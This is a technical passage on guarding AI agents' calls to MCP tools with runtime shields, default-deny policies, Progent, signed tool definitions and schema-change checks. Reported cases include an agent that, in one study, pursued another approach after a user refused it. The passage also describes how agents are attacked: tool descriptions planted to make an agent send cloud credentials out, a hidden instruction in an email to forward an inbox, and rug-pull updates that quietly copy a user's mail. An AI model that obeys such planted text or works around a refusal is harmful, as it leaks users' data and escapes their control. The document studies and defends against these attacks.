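First, a changed description can influence the language model. An attacker who controls a server might write in a tool's description that the agent must call it before every other task, or that deleting logs is routine. The guarantee still holds because it assumes nothing about the agent. Baheri and Wei tested a shield against hidden instructions. Without the shield, their largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, carried out the attack in 31 of 39 attacked episodes at the lower of two sampling temperatures. With the shield, the model proposed the forbidden deletion in all 39, and the shield blocked every one. The instruction was in a file rather than a tool description, but the shield reads neither.

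The guarantee covers only the rule, however. As Gu and Zhu note, a permitted call can still carry a secret in its arguments.

Second, the description can influence the shield's model. Someone has to write T(q, a) for each tool, and the description may be the only source because an MCP tool definition contains no code. If the description omits an outcome, T will omit it too, and the proof will no longer apply to the real tool.

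Such descriptions are common. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, and found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%). Another 2,170 tools had no description. 35% of the servers had at least one mismatch, so an agent that uses five servers picked at random from this collection would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.65⁵) of using at least one of them. The detector seems reliable. On 400 real examples that the researchers labeled by hand, 96% of the mismatches it flagged were real, and it found 97% of all mismatches.

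About a quarter of the mismatches (24.8%) were undeclared side effects. One tool was described as saving generated code to a file, but it also changed the file's permissions. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. The most common type (35.4%) was a description that included behavior missing from the code. For example, a trading tool was described as asking the user for approval before submitting an order, but it submitted the order without asking. Overclaiming is especially dangerous in a tool the shield relies on for safety. If `revoke_link` is described as revoking all links to a file but revokes only the newest, the shield will treat the state as N while an older link is still open.

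These figures do not measure how often a given shield would fail. A hidden upload doesn't matter to a rule that covers only public links. But a description can omit that the tool sometimes fails, even if everything in it is true. An engineer who distrusts a description can add the missing outcomes to T as a precaution, which never breaks the guarantee. For `revoke_link`, though, adding the possibility of failure shrinks the region to {N}, and the agent can no longer share files.

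## Is it enough to block every tool the shield does not know?

The simplest response to a new tool is to block it until someone adds it to the shield's model, a rule security engineers call default-deny. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it in 1975 as the principle of "fail-safe defaults", under which a system refuses access unless something explicitly grants it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier, and gave two reasons for it. The designers of a large system will overlook some objects, and it is safer if nobody can reach those. Mistakes are also found sooner, because a legitimate user soon runs into a missing permission, while a missing prohibition may go unnoticed.

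A default-deny shield handles calls to the old tools as before and blocks every call to a new one. The old guarantee still holds if the old tools work as modeled and the environment can do nothing new between calls, because every permitted call still leads only into the winning region and every state there still has a permitted call. The shield needs no information about the new tools, so errors in their descriptions don't affect the guarantee.

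However, the shield may no longer be maximally permissive. If a file-sharing server adds a `revoke_link` tool it previously lacked, a default-deny shield keeps blocking both `revoke_link` and `open_link` until someone computes a new shield.

### What blocking cannot prevent

Default-deny does not help when a tool disappears. If `revoke_link` disappears just after an agent opens a link, the agent can't revoke that link.

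Blocking every unknown tool is safe only if the agent can avoid a violation without calling one. It can cause a violation when developers replace a tool, which was one of the six most common kinds of change in *MCPEvol-Bench*. Suppose the server swaps `revoke_link` for a tool called `unshare` that does the same thing. With a correct model, an agent in L2 could call `unshare` and be safe. A default-deny shield blocks that call, and `revoke_link` now returns an error, so the agent cannot close the link.

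A new server can also do harm before the agent calls any of its tools. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, note that installing a local server means running its code with the user's full permissions, both during installation and each time the server starts. They add that Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar clients did not isolate servers by default. In the safety game, this code's actions are uncontrollable events, which can shrink the winning region.

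An attacker can also use the server's tool descriptions, because many clients add them to the model's prompt as soon as the user connects the server. A description could include an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to a "diagnostic tool". If the agent already has tools for reading files and sending data, it can follow the instruction without calling the new tool. A shield whose rule covers only public links wouldn't stop this. A client that blocks a tool should therefore also keep its description out of the prompt.

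Finally, the checker can only block calls that pass through it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers its policy checker in two forms. Users can run it as a proxy between an existing agent and its MCP servers without changing the agent's code, but the proxy can't protect tools that are built into the agent and bypass MCP. Developers can cover those tools too by adding a few lines of code to put the checker inside the agent.

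### Tools that hide other tools

Blocking unknown tools depends on recognizing them, and a checker usually does this by name. Checking names fails for general-purpose tools such as a shell, or a tool `call_tool(name, arguments)` that calls whichever function has the given name. The server can make new functions available through `call_tool` without changing its tool list.

Suppose the shield treats such a tool g as a single action, and F is the set of functions that g can reach. The model then has to allow for all of their outcomes:

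T(q, g) = the union of T(q, f) over all f in F.

When F gains a function, T(q, g) may gain outcomes, so a known tool g can have outcomes that the shield's model does not include. The shield's alphabet looks unchanged, so default-deny still allows calls to g.

Treating the tool as one action can also make shielding impossible. Suppose the file-sharing server offers `open_link`, `revoke_link` and `read_file` only through `call_tool`. A call from L1 may lead to N or X, so the first round of the algorithm removes L1. A call from L2 may lead to N or L1, so the second round removes L2. A call from N may lead to L2, so the third round removes N. The winning region is then empty, so no shield exists, even though the agent can do exactly what it could do before.

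The shield can fix this by reading the `name` argument. It can then treat `call_tool("revoke_link", ...)` as the action `revoke_link` and block every name it doesn't know. In general, the shield has to inspect whatever determines the call's effect. For a database tool, that is the query and any stored procedures it runs. For a web tool, it is the method, the address and the data sent.

A shell is much harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The agent could rewrite the script and run the same command again. A checker would have to analyze the script each time, and no algorithm can work out what every possible program will do.

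Many people write permission rules that don't account for this problem. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules allow any command that starts with `python` or `node`, which in practice is about the same as allowing every command. Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each call, does not apply such rules.

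When an agent calls tools by writing code, a checker can look for the calls in that code. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in CUGA, an IBM agent. After the agent writes a program, the system scans it for tool calls and pauses for human approval if it finds a sensitive one. A scan can miss a tool whose name the program puts together while running, so a shield should also check each call when the program makes it. The shield doesn't know the current state until then anyway.

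*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system for managing user consent that inspects arguments in a more elaborate way. It describes each call by the location it reads from, the destination of its output, the sensitivity of the data and the call's effects, such as reading or deleting. If a user lets the agent search `/project/sales/`, a later search of `/home/` with the same tool triggers a new request for consent. In 50 real agent sessions with 1,435 calls, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had allowed (95.5%). That is useful for managing consent, but a shield that missed the other 13 calls would provide no guarantee.

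Engineers can also avoid general-purpose tools. Errico and colleagues suggest replacing `execute_sql`, which accepts any database query, with narrow tools such as `get_revenue_for_month`. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this helps. The researchers gave a medical-records assistant based on GPT-5 either two generic web-request tools or eight specific ones, with no guardrails in either case. On 300 tasks, 39% of runs with the generic tools broke at least one rule that could be checked in code, compared with 23% with the specific tools. On 50 tasks in which the user tried to make the assistant break a rule, the figures were 78% and 62%. The assistant completed slightly fewer of the ordinary tasks with the specific tools, 59% instead of 64%. Narrow tools make a shield easier to build, but the shield is still needed because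 many violations remain.

### How Progent decides which calls to allow

Progent applies default-deny to arguments as well as names. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and may set conditions on the arguments. For example, a rule can allow `send_slack_msg` only if the recipient is `alice`. When the agent proposes a call, Progent

1. collects the rules for that tool;
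2. blocks the call if it matches a "forbid" rule;
3. otherwise lets it through if it matches an "allow" rule;
4. blocks it if no rule matches.

After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. By default it returns a message that gives the reason and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. Shi and colleagues illustrate why one policy may not be enough. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to Slack, which requires three more tools. But one of those messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Both the legitimate request and the malicious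 one reach the agent as tool output.

Progent therefore updates its policy in stages. After each call, the model first decides whether an update might be needed. It doesn't see the call's result at this point, so an attacker's text in the result can't influence the decision. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy P′. An SMT solver, which is a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, then compares P′ with the current policy P. Writing C(P) for the set of calls that P allows, it checks whether

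C(P′) ⊆ C(P).

If this holds, the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval from a person or under a rule set in advance. In the example, adding the three tools needs approval, restricting Slack messages to the user's own account doesn't, and adding `send_email` for the attacker would. The set of allowed calls can therefore never grow without approval, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

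Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while attackers hide instructions in the tool results. The agent still completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. In this test, GPT-4o, now an old model, was the agent and also wrote the policies. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of harmless ones.

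In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver therefore prevented nothing, and the low figures show how rarely the attacks got the policy model to allow what they needed. With the first policy and no updates, 2.5% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness.

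Unlike a shield, Progent checks each call separately and doesn't look ahead. Shi and colleagues treat every narrowing of the policy as safe because it only removes permissions. A shield can't assume this. If the model dropped `revoke_link` from the policy while a link was open, the solver would accept the update, and the agent could no longer obey the rule. The solver also compares only names and arguments, not effects. A rule that allows `call_tool` with any name already covers every function the server adds later, so Progent would allow those functions without anyone's approval.

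### Can tool output loosen the policy?

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that Progent's updates depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. An attacker has to fool the model twice, because each update takes two steps, but both steps rely on careful prompting. If a tool result contains an attack, the model might relax the policy. They recommend using a separate model, isolated from the agent's own, to evaluate updates.

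Their criticism concerns an earlier version of Progent, and the revised version addresses it with the solver. An attacker may get the model to draft any policy, but an expansion still won't take effect without approval. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the update process, including one that told the model to allow all tools. These raised the attack success rate only marginally, even with automatic approval of every expansion.

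The solver prevents silent loosening of the policy, but someone could still approve the wrong expansion. A separate model would not remove that risk, since an attacker might fool it too. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but this figure may understate the user's work. It is a share of updates, not of tasks, and the requests that remain are the difficult ones, where an attack can look like part of the job. Automatically denying every expansion was the most secure of the settings that needed no human, but it prevents the agent from finishing a task whose first policy left out a necessary tool.

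### What MCP clients do with new tools

Errico and colleagues write that almost all MCP hosts, the applications in which agents run, automatically enable new tools when a server adds them. On such a host, if a server update adds `delete_repository`, the agent gains access to it and the user may never find out. They cite no survey, and Cursor was evidently an exception for the user who had to restart a session to get new tools. A host that enables a tool automatically may still ask the user for approval before the agent calls it. According to Li and colleagues, the MCP specification requires the user's consent for tool calls but states that the protocol can't enforce this.

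Errico and colleagues propose that organizations keep an allowlist, a list of approved tools, and handle any other tool in three steps:

- **Block.** The agent receives a structured "tool unavailable" reply and no data from the tool.
- **Notify.** The user sees that the agent tried to use an unapproved tool.
- **Review.** An administrator examines the tool's definition and approves it, rejects it or hides it from the agent in future.

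In the last step, an organization that uses a shield would need to add the tool to the shield's model as well as approve it, before the shield allows the first call. Approval determines whether the agent may use the tool, but the model also has to include the states the tool can lead to. Otherwise, the shield may track the state incorrectly, as it did with `share_folder`.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

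Blocking a call doesn't necessarily stop an agent from completing its task. Hong and colleagues ran agents on three benchmarks with and without checks that blocked rule-breaking calls and explained why. Success rates were higher with the checks in every comparison. For GPT-5, they rose from 68% to 70% on airline customer service, from 59% to 72% for an in-car assistant, and from 59% to 67% on medical records with the eight specific tools. The airline difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the explanations help because an agent that learns why a call failed can try something else instead of ending with the wrong result.

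These agents had fixed sets of tools, and the checks stopped only calls that broke a rule. Default-deny also blocks harmless tools, some of which the agent may need. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler defense in which a model picks the tools that seem necessary at the start and removes the rest. This defense reduced task success more than Progent did, partly because it sometimes removed a tool that the task required. Neither study added a useful tool mid-task and then blocked it, so the effect of default-deny on task success remains unmeasured for agents whose tools keep changing.

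### The cost in human attention

A system that asks a person about every unknown tool can recover some of the lost tasks if the person pays attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

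The company was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the decline over the session fits what *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found in 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information for a sensible decision.

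Setting rules in advance doesn't necessarily help people block unrequested actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for 16, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group.

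Yan's experiment doesn't explain why the second group approved more, and some of that group's members joined later and weren't randomly assigned. But the results suggest that few ordinary users would choose default-deny for themselves. An organization that wants default-deny will probably have to set it centrally.

All these people were judging single actions. Deciding whether to admit a tool is a different task, and nobody seems to have measured how well people do it. Anthropic's figures give some reason for hope, because users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike it, but they evidently don't approve plans by reflex. Requests to admit a tool would probably be rare, like plans, if an agent's servers change only when developers update them. An agent that loads tools on demand would make such requests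 in almost every task, and its user would probably soon stop reading them.

### Four ways to treat an unknown tool

The next table compares four treatments, assuming that the old tools still work as modeled and that the new server does nothing on its own.

| Treatment | When the old guarantee holds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse silently | Always | No comparison with refusals that give a reason |
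| Ask a person | If the shield also gets a correct model of each approved tool | Anthropic and Yan measured approval of actions, not of tools |
| Admit read-only tools | If they really are read-only and the shield tracks their calls | Yan tested a classifier on tool definitions |
| Try the tool in a sandbox | If the sandbox contains every effect that the rule covers | No measurements for newly added tools |

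A silent refusal protects the rule as well as an explained one, but the agent can't tell a forbidden tool from a broken one. Even an agent that knows it was refused may look for a way around the refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. The interviewee could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the boundary. A shield stops a workaround that would break its rule, but only if the workaround passes through the shield.

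A shield could make an exception for read-only tools, and Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive ones from the start in their AgentDojo tests, but reading is not always harmless. In the link example, a new `preview_file` tool would use up one of the agent's remaining calls just as `read_file` does, so the shield has to count calls to it too. Someone also has to check that the tool is read-only. When Yan had a language model sort tools by their definitions, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category, though the test deliberately included difficult cases.

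A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Errico and colleagues recommend one for every MCP server, with no access to the user's credentials, a file system that is read-only by default, and network connections only to approved addresses. Sandboxing also limits what a server can do when none of its tools are called, which blocking the tools does not. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs its own configuration. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that approving calls automatically inside a sandbox is only as safe as the sandbox's configuration.

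Sandboxes also suit some tools better than others. A tool that edits local files can work on a copy, but `open_link` acts on a remote service, so a realistic trial would need a test account there. A trial also shows only what the tool did that time, while the shield's model has to include everything the tool could do. Errico and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark. In September 2025, when the server had about 1,500 downloads a week, someone changed its `send_email` tool to send the attacker a hidden copy of every message. A trial before that update would have shown nothing wrong.

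## When does a changed tool count as a new tool?

Under default-deny, the client must decide whether each tool on the current list is one that someone has already reviewed. If its test is too loose, the shield applies an old model to a tool that now does something else. If the test is too strict, someone has to review the tool again every time a developer corrects a typo.

Suppose the developers of the file-sharing server edit `read_file`. In version 1, the tool takes one argument, `path`, and rejects all others. Version 2 adds an optional second path, `publish_path`. If the caller supplies it, the server also creates a public link to the file at that address. Old calls behave as before. But `read_file` can now open a link, as `open_link` does, while in the shield's model, calling `read_file` in state N, where no link is open, still leaves the system in N.

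### Four tests of identity

The simplest test is to compare the tools' names. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes each tool as "uniquely identified by a name", but two servers can use the same name. The November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommended unique names only within a server, so a client should also compare servers.

A stricter client compares a hash of the tool's definition. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice two different texts never share one. The client stores the fingerprint when the user approves the tool and checks it whenever it fetches the tool list. It should hash the whole definition, with the fields in a fixed order so that reordering them doesn't look like an edit. mcp-scan used to hash only the description, and *SchemaCaps* reports that the scanner raised no warning when only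 a tool's schema had changed.

For the fourth test, the tool's provider gives each definition a version number and signs it with a private key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key and accepts only the version that the user approved.

The next table shows which changes to `read_file` each test would notice.

| Change | Name | Server and name | Definition hash | Signed version |
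|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another server offers a `read_file` | No | Yes | Yes, unless it copies the definition | Yes, unless it copies the signed definition |
| The developers reword the description | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| They add `publish_path` | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| They change only the code | No | No | No | Only if they issue a new version |

An impostor server can copy an approved tool definition along with its signature, because the signature authenticates the text but not the server that sends it. A client that checks hashes or signatures should therefore also verify the server's identity.

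Many clients still identify a tool by its name. *SchemaCaps* surveyed eight clients, libraries and scanners in September 2026. VS Code derives a tool's identifier from its name, so an approval still applies after any edit that keeps the name. Claude Code's permission rules also match names. Vercel's AI library can report changed definitions, but only if the developer turns this on. Of the six products whose behavior the survey could determine, none asks the user for approval again when a tool's schema starts to accept more inputs.

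### Tools that change after approval

A server can offer a harmless tool, wait until users have approved it, and then alter it. Security researchers call this a rug pull. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that later starts to search the user's documents for financial data. Because the user approved the tool weeks earlier, nothing prompts them to review it again.

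ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, is their proposed extension of MCP. The provider signs a definition that includes the schema, a version number and the permissions the tool needs. When a client receives a definition, it

1. rejects it if the signature is invalid;
2. asks the user for approval if the tool is new;
3. asks again if the version is newer than the approved one;
4. asks again if the version is the same but the hash has changed;
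5. follows a preset policy if the version is older than the approved one.

In the example, the client would ask about version 2 of `read_file`. If the developers added `publish_path` but left the version number at 1, the hash would still reveal the change.

ETDI works less well against the wallpaper tool, whose provider changes only the server code and keeps the label "v1.0", so the signature, version and hash all still match. ETDI requires a new version whenever a tool's functionality changes, but a client can't tell whether the provider has followed this rule. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests that its backend accepts. This would reveal a changed interface, but not new code behind the same interface. The declared permissions could stop the wallpaper tool if something outside the tool enforces them.

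A dishonest provider can also sign a harmful tool. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signature proves who published a piece of software, not what it does.

MCP does not require any of this. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalog of threats, notes that the protocol has no mandatory cryptographic check of a server's identity or content. A proposal to make servers publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool was still open in May 2026, according to *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from MCP Hangar. That software project has already built something similar. A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, also contains signed tool definitions.

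### Which edits give the agent more power

A hash treats a corrected typo and a new `publish_path` alike. *SchemaCaps* proposes a rule that tells them apart by comparing the old and new input schemas.

Let [S] be the set of calls that a schema S accepts. An update from S to S′ is backward compatible if

[S] ⊆ [S′],

so that every old call stays valid. Developers care about this because it means that the update won't break existing programs. Adding `publish_path` passes the test. But the test ignores the calls that only S′ accepts, and those are what the agent gains.

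SchemaCaps therefore checks inclusion in the opposite direction, one argument at a time. Let V_a(S) be the set of values that argument a can have in the calls that S accepts. If a call omits the argument, its value is the declared default, or ⊥ ("the server decides") if there is none. An old approval carries over only if

V_a(S′) ⊆ V_a(S)

for every argument a that carries authority. An argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, on whose behalf the tool acts, or how it executes. A file path usually does, while a limit on the number of search results does not. The client keeps its own list of harmless arguments and treats the rest as carrying authority. Without such a list, the rule checks every argument.

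In the example, version 1 rejects `publish_path`, so its only possible value is ⊥. In version 2 it can be ⊥ or any string. The new set of possible values is not contained in the old one, so the client asks the user.

Checking arguments separately is enough only if they are independent. Suppose a schema requires either `id` or `full_path`, and an updated version requires neither. A call could already omit either one, but now it can omit both, which leaves the server to determine what to act on. SchemaCaps prompts the user to decide such cases.

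Apart from undecided cases, it asks if

- the server's identity changes;
- the tool drops its read-only hint, or declares itself destructive;
- a schema that rejected undeclared arguments gains a new one, or starts to accept undeclared ones;
- an argument accepts new values, including null, or becomes optional;
- a declared default changes, or an argument disappears that was required or had a default.

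The hints are useful only as warnings. Clients must treat them as untrusted by default (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so an unchanged read-only hint does not guarantee that a tool won't write. SchemaCaps rightly reacts only when a hint changes to indicate more risk.

No algorithm can decide inclusion for every pair of JSON schemas. SchemaCaps uses an existing checker and, if the checker reports inclusion, searches at random for a call that contradicts that result. An earlier version of the rule silently accepted 27 of 330 widening changes in a synthetic benchmark, and the corrected version accepted none. The researchers also proved that if every update in a series actually satisfies the condition, the last version admits nothing that the approved one did not.

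### How often the user would have to decide

To measure how often such changes happen, *SchemaCaps* collected up to 20 releases per server from January 2025 to September 2026. It covered the official reference servers and the 15 most downloaded third-party servers on npm that would list their tools without real credentials. It obtained tool lists from 604 releases of 39 servers, which gave 565 pairs of successive releases.

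Between releases, 1,197 tools changed their input schema. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, and 412 of those let some argument take new values. Human annotators found at least 76 compatible changes in which an argument that carries authority was new or accepted more values. In one, the server Desktop Commander added an optional `shell` argument to its tool for running commands. A rule about permitted commands may have been written for a particular shell, and the agent could now choose another one. The `publish_path` example is also realistic, because a mobile-automation server added two local-path arguments to 37 tools.

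The table shows how many approval requests each rule would have caused for existing tools. The averages are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| The client asks again if | Requests | Per update, official servers | Per update, third-party servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | 0.32 | 8.3 |
| the input schema changes | 1,197 | 0.26 | 4.9 |
| SchemaCaps can't rule out a widening | 645 | 0.12 | 2.7 |
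| an old call might fail | 617 | 0.07 | 2.6 |

Every rule would also have triggered requests about 907 new tools. SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule trigger almost the same number of requests, but about different changes. The compatibility rule accepts all 412 compatible widenings without a request.

These servers are not a random sample, and a few of them cause most of the requests. A client could also combine the requests from one update, so 37 edited tools need not produce 37 separate requests. Nobody has yet tested whether users would find the requests sensible. The researchers worry that 645 requests over 21 months would lead people to approve without reading.

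### Why a shield needs a stricter rule

SchemaCaps protects permissions, so it silently accepts an update that only removes functionality, as Progent does. A shield can't silently accept such an update, because the agent may need the removed call, for example to revoke a link.

A shield's client should therefore send a request after any compatible widening and after any change that might make old calls fail. In the researchers' data, that would have meant at least 412 + 617 = 1,029 requests, only 14% fewer than sending one after every schema change, so a plain hash of the schema does nearly as well as this rule. An engineer could avoid more requests by applying the strict test only to tools the agent needs to stay safe, such as `revoke_link`, and SchemaCaps to the others. This works if the shield's model already covers what happens when one of those other tools rejects a call.

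Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, grades changes by severity. Removing a tool or parameter is "critical", adding an optional parameter is a "warning", and changing a description is "info". The "critical" grade for removals suits a shield, but adding the optional parameter `publish_path` should be critical too. A separate check in the same draft treats any changed hash as critical, so correcting a typo in a description could be graded both "info" and "critical".

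SchemaCaps can also miss a change because JSON Schema, the format of MCP's input schemas, accepts undeclared arguments unless a schema forbids them. If version 1 of `read_file` had not forbidden them, a call with `publish_path` would have been valid, and the server would have ignored the extra argument. Version 2 would then start acting on that argument without enlarging the set of accepted values, so SchemaCaps would carry over the old approval.

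The shield can prevent this with a default-deny rule for arguments, which blocks any call with an argument that isn't in the shield's model. The agent can keep making the old calls while someone reviews the new argument, as long as those calls still have the same effects.

### New code behind an unchanged definition

Comparing definitions can't establish that a tool still behaves the same, because developers can change its code without changing its definition, as DBHub's did. For example, new code in `read_file` could make every read create a public link. *SchemaCaps* staged a change of this kind, and none of the rules it compared detected the change.

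When a server runs on the user's own machine, the client can check the server's code directly. Kraishan recommends that clients store a hash of each package and tell the user about any deviation. The hash should also cover the package's dependencies. Three of the seven tools that drifted in *ProbeID* did so after a reinstallation, because the software development kit they use accepts a range of versions of one library. The form of their error messages changed.

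When a hash fixes the code, an engineer can read it and work out which outcomes the model must include. But if the program downloads more code while it runs, or passes calls to an outside service as a local server for a file-sharing website would, the hash fixes only the part on the user's machine.

A remote server's operator can replace the code at any time. The client can store the server's network address, as Kraishan also recommends, but new code can run at the same address. The remaining options are to observe the server or limit what it can do.

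ProbeID observes a tool by recording its responses to as many as 512 test calls when the user admits it. Later, the client repeats a secret random selection of these calls and compares the results. If a tool has changed on a fraction φ of possible inputs, and always gives the same response to the same input, it passes m random test calls with a probability of about

(1 − φ)ᵐ.

A test with 64 calls would miss a change that affects 5% of inputs about 4% of the time. In experiments with eight altered tools, an exact comparison of responses accepted the altered version in 15.4% of trials with 8 calls, 0.6% with 32, and none with 64 or more. Two other altered tools always passed because none of the recorded calls triggered the change.

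For a shield, the more serious problem is that *ProbeID* checks only a tool's responses. If `read_file` returns the right text but also publishes the file, no number of test calls will reveal the publishing. Test calls also execute the tool, so the client can safely repeat them only for read-only tools or in a sandbox. It can't safely repeat them for `open_link` and `revoke_link`, the tools that matter most for shielding, on the user's real account.

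*MCPShield* (2026), which is not a shield in the sense used here, uses side effects to detect changes in a tool. A language model periodically scores how far a server's behavior has drifted, using signs such as contact with a new internet domain, a file write or a new process. The model is instructed to give high scores only to behavior that is risky or contradicts the tool's description. This method can detect a change only after it has happened, and a client can't see which files a remote server writes.

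Limiting a server's permissions can protect against a changed tool even if nobody detects the change. If the file-sharing server acts through an access token that can't create links, new code in `read_file` can't use that token to create one. This protection fails if the file-sharing company runs the server, since it already controls the files.

The limits on a tool also have to match the rule they enforce. Aun and colleagues generated 91 variants of signed tools with hidden code that leaks data. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's own host, but none of the 20 that used a permitted host. Their alternative runs each call in a fresh copy of the tool that holds only data its destination may see, and they detected no leak in 153 attack runs. But this method isn't meant to stop harmful commands to a permitted service, so a local tool could still open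 a public link.

### What the shield may assume

The next table adds a hash of a local server's code to the four tests.

| What has stayed the same | What the shield may assume | When a new review is due |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Nothing about effects | Never after an edit |
| Server and name | The same operator is responsible, if the server's identity is reliable | When the server changes; 4.2% of registry servers with several versions had moved to another host |
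| Definition hash | The arguments are the same, but their effects may differ | 2,004 times in the 565 updates |
| Signed version | The provider stands by the definition | At least as often as with the hash; for every tool in every release if all tools share the server's version number |
| Code hash, including dependencies | The program is the same, but outside services may differ | Whenever the package or a dependency changes |

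Only the code hash provides a technical reason to keep the shield's old model of a tool's effects. With any of the other tests, the shield must either rely on the operator or provider, or use a model that includes everything the tool could do with its access.

The second option can require many extra calls. Suppose `read_file` might secretly open a link, and `revoke_link` reliably closes every link on the account. After each read from N, the shield must treat the agent as being in L2, with two calls left. An agent that only needs to read files must then use every third call for `revoke_link`, even if the developers never change the code. A token that can't create links would make those calls unnecessary if the server has no other access to the account.

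## Can one shield cover tools it has never seen?

An engineer may not know which tools an agent will have next month, but may still know which of their possible effects matter to the rule. In the link example, a call can only open a public link, close it, or do neither. An algorithm can compute the shield over these three effects instead of over named tools. When a new tool arrives, someone writes a *tool contract* stating which of the effects it can have, and the finished shield covers the tool immediately. A shield that leaves unknowns such as a tool's effects open and fills them in at runtime is a *parametric shield*.

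### Effects and contracts

Let E be a finite set of effects, and let T_E(q, e) be the set of states to which effect e can lead from state q. For the link example, T_E is the table of outcomes from the start, with "opens", "closes" and "neither" in place of `open_link`, `revoke_link` and `read_file`. The contract K(b) of a tool b is a non-empty set of effects. According to its contract, a call to b in state q can lead to

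T(q, b) = the union of T_E(q, e) over all e in K(b).

The winning region still depends on the available tools, but only through their contracts. Three effects allow seven different contracts, and an agent's tools can combine these in 127 ways. In the link example, the 127 combinations come down to three cases:

- If some tool has the contract {closes}, the region is {N, L2, L1}.
- If no tool has that contract but at least one contract omits "opens", the region is {N}.
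- If every contract includes "opens", the region is empty.

The engineer can work this out before deployment, and the shield then looks up the right case whenever the tool list changes. The lookup doesn't help an agent that is already in L2 when its only reliable way to close links disappears.

A complete table soon becomes too large, since five effects allow 31 contracts and about two billion combinations of them. It takes less computation to find the winning region for a few tools that are sure to stay, and to keep that region when other tools are added. This is safe because adding a tool never shrinks the winning region. However, the shield may then block calls that a new tool has made safe.

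### What a contract must include

Let R(q, b) be the set of states to which a real call to b can lead from q. The contract is *sound* if, for every state q in the winning region W,

R(q, b) ⊆ T(q, b).

A contract meets this condition if it includes every effect the tool can have. If all contracts are sound and the agent starts in W, it never leaves W and the shield always permits at least one call.

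The proof is by induction on tool calls. Suppose the agent is in a state q in W. The shield permits b only if T(q, b) ⊆ W. Since R(q, b) ⊆ T(q, b), the real next state is also in W, which contains only safe states. Every state in W passes the CPre test, so the shield permits some tool there too, and the same argument applies to the next call.

If a contract omits an effect, the guarantee can fail in two ways. The omitted effect may take the agent directly out of W, or it may lead to another state inside W. In the second case the shield then tracks the wrong state, as it did when it treated `share_folder` like `read_file`. An omission does no harm in a state where the shield blocks the tool, or where the omitted effect leads only to states that the contract already covers. In L2, for example, "opens" and "neither" both lead to L1.

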